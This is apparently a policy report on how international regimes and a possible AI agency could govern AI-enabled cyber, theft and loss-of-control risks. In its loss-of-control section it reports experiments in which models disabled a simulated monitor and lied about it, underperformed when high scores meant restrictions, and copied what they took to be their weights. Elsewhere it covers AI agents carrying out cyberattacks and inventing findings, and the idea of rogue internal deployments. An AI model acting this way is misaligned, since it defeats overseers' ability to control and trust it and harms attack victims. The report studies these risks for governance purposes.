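Two treaties deal with criminals. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 parties. Each party must make it a crime to break into computers, intercept data or sabotage a network, and must preserve electronic evidence and help foreign police. The UN Convention against Cybercrime covers much of the same ground but is open to every country. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 states ratify it. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that it could help governments pursue dissidents and well-meaning security researchers.

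The Budapest Convention also requires members to outlaw making or selling hacking tools. The offence covers only tools designed or adapted primarily for committing crimes, requires criminal intent, and exempts authorised testing. Like the laws on biological and chemical weapons, it can therefore apply much more easily to a customer who uses a model to build an attack program than to the company that trained the model.

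France and the United Kingdom began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 out of concern about companies that sell spyware and other intrusion tools. More than 20 governments have endorsed its 2025 code of practice, which covers how they buy, use and regulate such tools themselves. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, France told other members in July 2026 that talks were starting that week on voluntary guidelines for the industry. These guidelines would address companies directly, which is rare in this regime, but the companies are ones that sell intrusion as a product.

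| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | States | Spare critical infrastructure, stop attacks from their territory, cooperate | No |
| International law | States | Respect sovereignty, refrain from force, settle disputes peacefully | Yes, but states dispute how it applies |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Member states, which prosecute people and companies | Outlaw hacking and help foreign police | Yes |
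| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | The same | Much the same, for a wider membership | Yes, once in force |
| Pall Mall code, 2025 | Governments that endorse it | Control the trade in commercial hacking tools and their own use of them | No |

### A permanent forum with a veto for everyone

The Global Mechanism replaced a series of temporary UN groups in 2026. Its work has five pillars: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures, and capacity building (help for countries with weak defences). The most concrete confidence-building measure, running since May 2024, is a directory of officials in each country whom other countries can contact during an incident.

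The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a full meeting in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups meet separately for more technical discussion. The first deals with "specific challenges" in cybersecurity, according to UNODA's summary of its mandate, and the second deals with capacity building. States take all decisions by consensus. According to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), Russia and Iran insisted at the organisational session in March that consensus must also govern the thematic groups' agendas, recommendations and dealings with outsiders.

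The rules for admitting outside organisations matter because companies own most of the networks and build nearly all the AI models. A single government can keep an organisation out of the full meetings without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted the eight objecting states, but none relented, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Western governments use the rule too. Estonia, with the support of the whole EU, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which the EU accuses of helping Russian cyber operations.

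The thematic groups' first meetings are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 in New York, the same days as the last session of the BWC Working Group in Geneva. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists the first group's topic as emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, which is easily broad enough to include AI. The chair has assembled a pool of experts and circulated questions in advance. The outcome can only be modest, because the groups are informal and have to send any recommendations to the full meeting in 2027.

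### What governments said about AI in July

The 2025 report that created the Mechanism had already called for AI systems to be safe and secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. By the first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026, South Korea thought that frontier models had transformed the threat since that report. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, described attackers using new models to exploit unknown flaws almost as soon as they were discovered. Canada cited a joint warning from its own cybersecurity agency and those of Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies said frontier models had an unprecedented ability to find flaws, work out how to exploit them and coordinate the stages of an attack.

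Governments disagreed about how much AI was changing cyber operations. Singapore thought the change was fundamental, while France thought AI had made attacks faster and more numerous but had not yet changed their nature.

They disagreed much more about what the Mechanism should do. China suggested global standards and a system for testing the risks of large AI models, and complained of governance by private companies and "small circles" of countries. Türkiye made the most detailed proposal, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the first day. It wanted the Mechanism to consider shared risk assessments, voluntary norms and safeguards for developing high-capacity models, rules on access to the most sensitive capabilities, and a structured way to report incidents involving AI. It also wanted closer links with international work on AI governance.

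That would cover a good part of an AI agency's work, and several governments did not want the Mechanism to take it on. Estonia told the meeting that the Mechanism was not a forum for negotiating rules on AI governance, though it should examine how AI changes cyber threats. New Zealand and Israel warned against duplicating other UN processes. The United States rejected any new binding agreements, and its statement on threats did not mention AI. Brazil was concerned about overlap with forums outside the UN, and wanted the UN to absorb the discussions on AI and cybersecurity that groups of like-minded countries were holding there.

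López is unusually well placed to connect the two subjects because she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva two weeks before the July session. EU Cyber Direct sees this as an advantage that may not last, since the Mechanism's chair changes every two years and nothing else yet links the two processes.

### Attacks that AI agents carried out

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, is the best-known account of such an attack. In September, Anthropic had found a group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.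 Claude's reports also included false successes and invented findings, so the attackers had to check them. That much human supervision might keep such a campaign outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, even if it did enormous damage.

Criminals with less skill have also benefited. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited ability who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. When a target had decent defences, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. Both cases support France's view better than Singapore's, because AI mainly let one person or a small group use familiar methods against many more victims.

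Controlled tests suggest that this may not last. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, solved 73 per cent of expert-level security exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level a year earlier. The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10.

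The simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what a model can do to a weakly defended organisation. Many real organisations are weakly defended, including small hospitals and town councils. The test is also eight months old and predates OpenAI's warning about Astra.

Developers of closed models can watch for attackers and suspend their accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025. But suspending accounts can't stop attackers who can download a model of similar ability. In October, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that downloadable models take six to seven months to catch up with closed ones. If the estimate holds, a capability that first appears in a closed model just after one annual meeting of the Global Mechanism will be available in a downloadable model well before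 the next.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The same ability has helped defenders find many flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026.

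Most of the recorded flaws were already in the software before anyone reported them, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that software has become less safe. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. But because the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has too, and defenders rarely know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

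Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a correction that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. Through its Glasswing programme, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covers a critical review of the company's public list by VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. The real rate is probably higher, because some fixes may be finished but unrecorded and some reports are recent.

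Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. Germany told the July session that AI was putting increasing strain on maintainers, and that small and poorly funded countries were finding it especially hard to keep up with repairs. A model that finds 5,000 flaws is therefore most useful to whoever can act on them fastest. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix every flaw that matters on every machine.

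Damage from cyberattacks also tends to build up over many incidents. According to the German delegation, a German business association put the country's losses from cyberattacks at around $230 billion in one year. California's thresholds apply to single incidents, so a thousand AI-assisted attacks costing $10 million each would add up to $10 billion without any of them reaching the financial threshold. An agency with a similar mandate could have no authority over these attacks even as their total cost grew very large.

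A single cyberattack could also be catastrophic. The British delegation described a failed attack on Poland's energy system that could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. The delegation attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

### Why the rules for weapons fit badly

A weapons treaty depends on governments being willing to give something up. For biological and chemical weapons, they gave up the hostile purpose itself, which the general purpose criterion separates from medicine and industry. They have not done so in cyberspace, where the norms call for sparing certain targets but leave states free to build, buy and keep tools for attacking others.

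Even if governments agreed to ban AI tools for cyberattacks, they would struggle to separate them from defensive ones. A bank's security team and a thief need the same skill to find a flaw in the bank's systems, and differ in what they do after finding it. An AI model that refuses to help strangers grow dangerous viruses does little harm to society, because few people have a good reason to ask. But if it refused to find security flaws, defenders would lose one of their best tools, while determined attackers would turn to other models.

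This creates a problem about access that doesn't arise with smallpox samples, since nobody complains that an American biology laboratory won't share them on equal terms. A developer that gives a powerful model only to trusted defenders may prevent many attacks, but it also chooses which countries' banks and hospitals get protection first. France warned in July of a divide between countries that can use frontier models and assess their risks and countries that can't, and Algeria feared that the digital divide would become a "security divide".

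Governments that would write the rules also carry out cyberattacks. In July Iran accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day during their military campaign in February 2026. Israel replied that its operations were lawful and accused Iran of attacking hospitals. A week before the session, EU members and the United Kingdom had jointly accused Russia of a long series of attacks, and Russia called the charges fabricated. China accused an unnamed country of building AI into its plans for offensive cyber operations. Governments with such plans have a reason to keep inspectors away from the models they use.

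The American delegation argued that a binding agreement is impossible while some members are attacking others, but the Soviet Union joined the BWC and ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of it. Mistrust and cheating therefore do not make a treaty impossible, though they can make it ineffective if nobody can check compliance. Checking would be harder in cyberspace because a state can copy an attack program in seconds and hide it on any computer. According to the United Nations transcript of the next meeting, Pakistan said that armies and spies adapt commercial software and cloud services, which makes it exceptionally hard to stop such tools spreading.

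Disputes over who carried out an attack make enforcement harder still. Russia complained that its accusers had published no evidence and had not used the UN's contact directory. France and Germany replied that they had raised the matter through the proper channels. Outsiders usually have to decide whom to trust, because governments often keep their best evidence secret to avoid revealing how they obtained it, and states increasingly work through criminals and volunteers whose links to them are deniable.

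AI can make cyberattacks easier or harder to attribute. An attacker who uses a company's model leaves a record of requests with that company, which may be better evidence than anything on the victim's computers. Anthropic relied on such records when it attributed the 2025 campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, though security researchers criticised it for publishing too little for others to check. Attribution is harder when the attacker runs a downloaded model, because no company has a record of the requests.

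### A safeguard that no cyber norm asks for

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent. On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

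The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The effect was probably limited because much of the skill comes from the ability to program and work through long problems, and a company could not sell a model without those abilities. People who download the model may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed by training it further on their own material.

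It was still a real safeguard, and it works without anyone monitoring users. Nothing in the cyber regime required or recommended it. The UN norms do not address model developers, the crime treaties provide for punishment after an offence, and the Pall Mall code covers a different industry. The measure is more like a laboratory's decision not to keep a dangerous strain than like anything diplomats have negotiated about cyberspace. Because Moonshot acted alone, there is no agreed test of whether 81 per cent is low enough to publish.

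### What is left for an AI agency

An AI agency would add little by writing another general account of AI-enabled threats. The first thematic group can do that, national cybersecurity agencies already publish warnings, and the five agencies that Canada cited have begun to issue them jointly. Training for poorer countries is also well covered, at least in principle. The second thematic group exists for that purpose, and EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) puts the EU's commitments to such work at €140 million.

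The agency would need information that is spread across thousands of organisations. National emergency teams know which attacks succeed, software maintainers know which flaws are still unpatched, and AI companies know what their customers have asked for. Signals intelligence agencies probably know the most about how a serious attack on a power grid would work, partly because some have prepared such attacks. They would have the same reasons for secrecy as nuclear weapons laboratories, and stronger reasons to want the AI models for themselves.

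An international agency would mainly add authority over models before release, which neither the Mechanism nor the crime treaties provide. It could run the same tests on American and Chinese models, including attacks on networks with active defenders, and publish comparable results. It could also require developers to give defenders a head start. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six or seven months, software companies and hospitals would have about that long to find and repair the flaws a new model can exploit before everyone has an equivalent. The agency could make sure that defenders in Ghana or Tonga, as well as those in California, got access during that period. China has proposed global testing, but the United States would have to drop its opposition for the most important models to be included.

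None of this would restrain governments' own hacking. An agency that tested models would still find unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide, and some of its member states would be eager to exploit them. It would have to tell the software's maintainers without telling its members, even though its staff would come from those members' governments. The OPCW and the IAEA also guard secrets, but an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws immediately. It might be safest for the agency never to hold such a list and to have model developers report flaws directly to the maintainers.

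## Risks that arise in the model and have no treaty body

The biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber regimes already forbid or discourage many of the harms feared from AI, but they govern weapons, materials and the conduct of states. No treaty regulates how companies train general-purpose models, what they test them for, how they protect them from theft or whether they publish them. Supporters of a separate AI agency can therefore concede nearly all of this overlap and still argue that the existing rules apply too late, after someone has built a model and begun to use it.

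Some dangers also arise at the AI developer, before anyone makes a weapon or attacks a network. An AI system might escape its operators' control, or speed up AI research so much that people cannot supervise it. Someone might steal a model, or its developer might publish it and later regret it.

### Losing control of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files does not meet this definition if its operator can switch it off. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, which governments started at the Bletchley summit.

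The risk can start in training, which rewards behaviour that developers can measure, and this may not be what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown, because either would help it reach the goal.

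To cause a catastrophe, an AI system with a wrong goal would also have to be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, and someone would have to give it access to important systems or resources. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud accounts can rent servers, unlike a customer-service chatbot.

Much of the evidence for these risks comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its weights. The researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results are weak evidence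 of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. They have already become better at long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tests can measure.

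METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge. Starting one would be much easier than keeping it going once engineers were looking for it. METR has also investigated how agents reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

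The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) similarly states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of agents disobeying them is accumulating.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some think it could plausibly result in human extinction. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Further testing may not settle the disagreement, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a good result may mean only that the model detected the test. The older inspectorates have little experience with this problem, because the materials they inspect, such as nerve-agent ingredients, don't change when an inspector arrives.

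### AI that speeds up AI research

A company that uses its best model to write code and run experiments may sooner get a better model, which it can then use in the same way. The United Nations panel warns that this loop makes loss of control more likely, since people may be supervising systems that can outsmart them. The loop could also lead sooner to the biological and cyber capabilities that the older regimes address. It runs inside the company, so a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover it.

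By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In a more open-ended project on AI safety, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

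The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks of work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

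A doubling would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and only the algorithms have sped up. They must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally:

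*pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

If computing power for experiments keeps growing at its past rate, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra considers a speedup of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much labour, and settles on roughly ten times because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain.

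The answer depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic requires algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise a little more than threefold. Staff estimates are a weak check. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an employee survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size and how the company had framed the questions.

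Researchers also disagree about whether the loop can keep accelerating. Some improvements in algorithms help only in very large training runs, so better ideas may not be enough without more chips. Davidson (2026) accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks its effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress. Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but concedes that it could if chips or electricity run short, or if models never learn to judge which problems are worth working on.

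### Stolen weights and published weights

A model's weights are a computer file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Developers can make theft harder by limiting who can access the weights and how quickly data can leave their network, but these measures cost money and slow down their own researchers.

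Public evidence on model theft is thin, partly because companies and spies both have reasons to keep quiet. The best-known leak came in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company shared it with selected researchers. Recent evidence is mostly indirect. AI models have become much better at hacking, and the attackers Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 had targeted technology companies. Thieves may also want a company's methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that if a developer discovers better algorithms but agrees not to use them, someone else can still steal them.

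Cybercrime treaties cover breaking into a developer's systems to steal model weights, but they don't set standards for how well the developer must protect those weights. In the nuclear regime, the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its members to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. Governments have agreed on nothing similar for AI models.

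Publishing a model's weights has some of the same effects as theft, except that the developer does it deliberately and everyone gets a copy. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, so a safeguard that works only on closed models delays that misuse only briefly.

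Open release also has benefits. Universities can study open models, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records abroad. The United Nations panel adds that the producer cannot later withdraw access, which matters to governments that depend on foreign technology. Defenders of open release can also argue that one more open model adds little danger when an equally capable one is already available, but this argument does not apply to the first open model with a given capability.

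CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a compromise in which the degree of openness would depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. Someone would have to judge the demonstration before publication, and no existing international body has that job.

### One model, several dangers

The case for a separate agency also rests on risks that existing regimes cover. If a developer trains a model that is better at long technical problems, the same improvement may help a user modify a virus, plan the synthesis of a nerve agent and break into a bank's computers. The BWC, the CWC and the cyber norms each cover one of those acts, but all three involve the same model, which the developer stores in one set of data centres and may release on a single day. A body that could examine the model there would address all three dangers at once.

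This common-cause argument defines the field by the source of the risks, the models, although the harms could appear in any laboratory, chemical plant or computer network in the world. Frontier models come from very few places. The United Nations panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. About 91 per cent came from the private sector.

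METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what inspectors would do. Its team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

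Inspectors could also read the training data and algorithms, and further train a model to reveal abilities its developer had hidden, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors. According to the UN panel, government experts now mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

How much of this work is really common to all the dangers varies from task to task.

| Work at the developer | What one team could do for every danger | What still differs |
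|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Get full access to the model and bring out its abilities | The test tasks and the pass mark |
| Safeguards against misuse | Check that filters and account suspensions work | Which requests to block |
| Security of weights | Nearly all of it | How strong the protection needs to be |
| Oversight of internal AI agents | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Release | Make one decision about the whole model | The evidence behind it |

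The argument is strongest for security, because someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. It is weaker for safeguards. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, but this gave no protection against misuse in biology. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US government does not detect questions about nerve agents.

### Who decides where danger begins

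Evaluators need a threshold for what score counts as dangerous. The UN panel objects that developers set these thresholds themselves, without a standard evaluation or outside verification.

An agency could do the verification with one evaluation procedure, but for weapons it would depend on biodefence institutes and nuclear weapons laboratories for much of the knowledge and for its most important numbers.

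No existing treaty body covers loss of control, so an AI regulator would have no such body's work to draw on. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mandatory measures are justified. Capabilities may also combine in ways that separate tests miss. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking but very persuasive might get a password by asking an employee for it.

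Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. A result anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times can't settle whether a company has passed 2. Anthropic stated in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold.

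### Measuring the frontier

An agency would first have to decide which models to test. Computing power is a convenient criterion because a company knows, even before training ends, roughly how much it has used. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, including some that advanced the frontier.

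backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That makes the criterion less useless today, but it doesn't stop the decline. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

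States could lower the limit as efficiency improved, but a lower limit would cover more developers, including many with harmless models. One of the best arguments for treating catastrophic AI risk as a separate field is that few companies are involved, and that argument weakens as training gets cheaper.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts unseen text after its initial training:

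*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)*

A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Either measure reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not.

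But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An agency that looked only at loss would have rated the two models about equally capable.

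Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a developer that builds a model unable to produce the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A gain of ten points on a benchmark may be trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other. An agency would probably have to use several measures and let its staff make exceptions, which is sensible but gives governments and companies more to dispute.

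### Dangers outside the boundary

Rules limited to frontier developers would leave out most of the specialised biology tools that worry the BWC's members. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's commentary on the review by Bengio and colleagues, reports that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both risky and free for anyone to copy. Only 3 per cent of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards.

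The agency could add a special rule for biology tools of any size, but it would then be choosing what to regulate by the possible harm, which the common-cause argument was meant to make unnecessary.

The list of catastrophic risks may also grow. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 review to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The shorter list still includes job losses and people's growing reliance on AI companions. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, covers a wider set of issues, including children's rights and the neglect of most of the world's languages.

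Large-scale manipulation is the most likely addition, since the EU's code and Google's policy already include it. Bengio and colleagues found that in experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread. The UN panel cites research in which additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the right instructions increased persuasiveness by up to another 27 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of such models' claims were probably misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

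An agency could measure a model's persuasiveness before release and ask the developer to reduce it. But the panel also found that persuasion in practice depends partly on the algorithms that decide what people see, and social media companies run many of those. An agency that inspected only the developer would not learn how far a false story would spread or who would pay to spread it.

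## How organisations with overlapping mandates divide the work

An AI agency would cover some of the same subjects as the OPCW, the BWC's members and the UN's cyber forum, however its founders defined its mandate. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping regimes on one issue with no single authority to divide the work among them. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea in their 2004 article *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, from a long dispute over who owns plant genes.

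### How governments end up with several bodies for one problem

For most of history, anyone could take a seed and breed from it. Biotechnology made plant genes much more valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, and governments began to fight over them in several international forums at once. In 1983 developing countries used their majority in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to declare all plant genetic resources a common heritage, including varieties that seed companies had bred. The United States preferred the world trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. The resulting 1994 agreement requires countries to protect new plant varieties with patents or something equivalent. Developing countries had already written their demand for a share of the profits into the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

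Governments take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want, a practice known as forum shopping. Largely the same states joined the trade and biodiversity agreements, but trade ministers handled one and environment ministers the other, so governments accepted conflicting rules. Some of the conflict was deliberate. A government that dislikes a rule can write an incompatible one elsewhere in the hope of reopening the first, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. The FAO did little about the conflict for much of the 1990s. Its members did not adopt a new treaty to resolve it until the start of the 2000s, nearly two decades after their first declaration.

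Negotiators who want to avoid such clashes often add a savings clause, which provides that a new agreement leaves an older one intact. Lawyers still argue about how well these clauses work. Negotiators also write vague rules and leave the details to whoever has to apply them, especially when a public deadline forces them to agree on something. Governments founding an AI agency at a summit would face such a deadline, and might well announce that the agency will complement the OPCW but leave its staff to work out how to divide the work.

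### When several bodies do better than one

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, see more merit in overlap. They think it arises partly because climate change is several problems that need different solutions. Countries with similar interests also form small clubs, and members of an existing organisation find it easier to set up another beside it than to rebuild it.

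A regime complex lets governments accept some rules without accepting all of them, and lets each body change at its own speed. One body may also succeed where another fails. Keohane and Victor cite studies finding that the Montreal Protocol, written to protect the ozone layer, had done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, which governments wrote for that purpose.

An organisation can do harm simply because it has no rivals. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poor ones and count them as their own, but perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits represented no real cut. Members found the scheme very hard to reform. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade asking to join the group of countries with emission targets so that it could trade carbon credits, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

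Several bodies can also block one another or compete by offering laxer rules. Keohane and Victor therefore propose six tests:

- coherence, or whether the rules fit together;
- accountability, or whether someone answers for the results;
- effectiveness, which requires sensible rules and reasonable compliance;
- determinacy, or whether everyone can tell what the rules require;
- sustainability, or whether the arrangement would survive a political shock;
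- epistemic quality, which includes the ability to revise rules as the science changes.

They also insist on comparing a regime complex with a single body that governments might accept, rather than with an ideal one. In a lecture of the same title, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better.

The case for letting governments choose which climate rules to accept applies only partly to AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting helps, even if its neighbour does nothing. But if eleven developers withhold a dangerous model and a twelfth publishes the weights of an equivalent one, anyone can download it. Letting governments choose their rules therefore does much more harm in AI, where one exception can undo everyone else's restraint.

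### Six considerations for a central AI body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied this research to AI. They found two considerations that favour a central institution, two that count against it and two that could go either way.

| Consideration | Which way it points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
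| Efficiency and participation | One body | Poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend many separate meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Campaigners got a landmine ban by leaving a deadlocked forum, but rich countries also moved patent rules to a forum that suited them |
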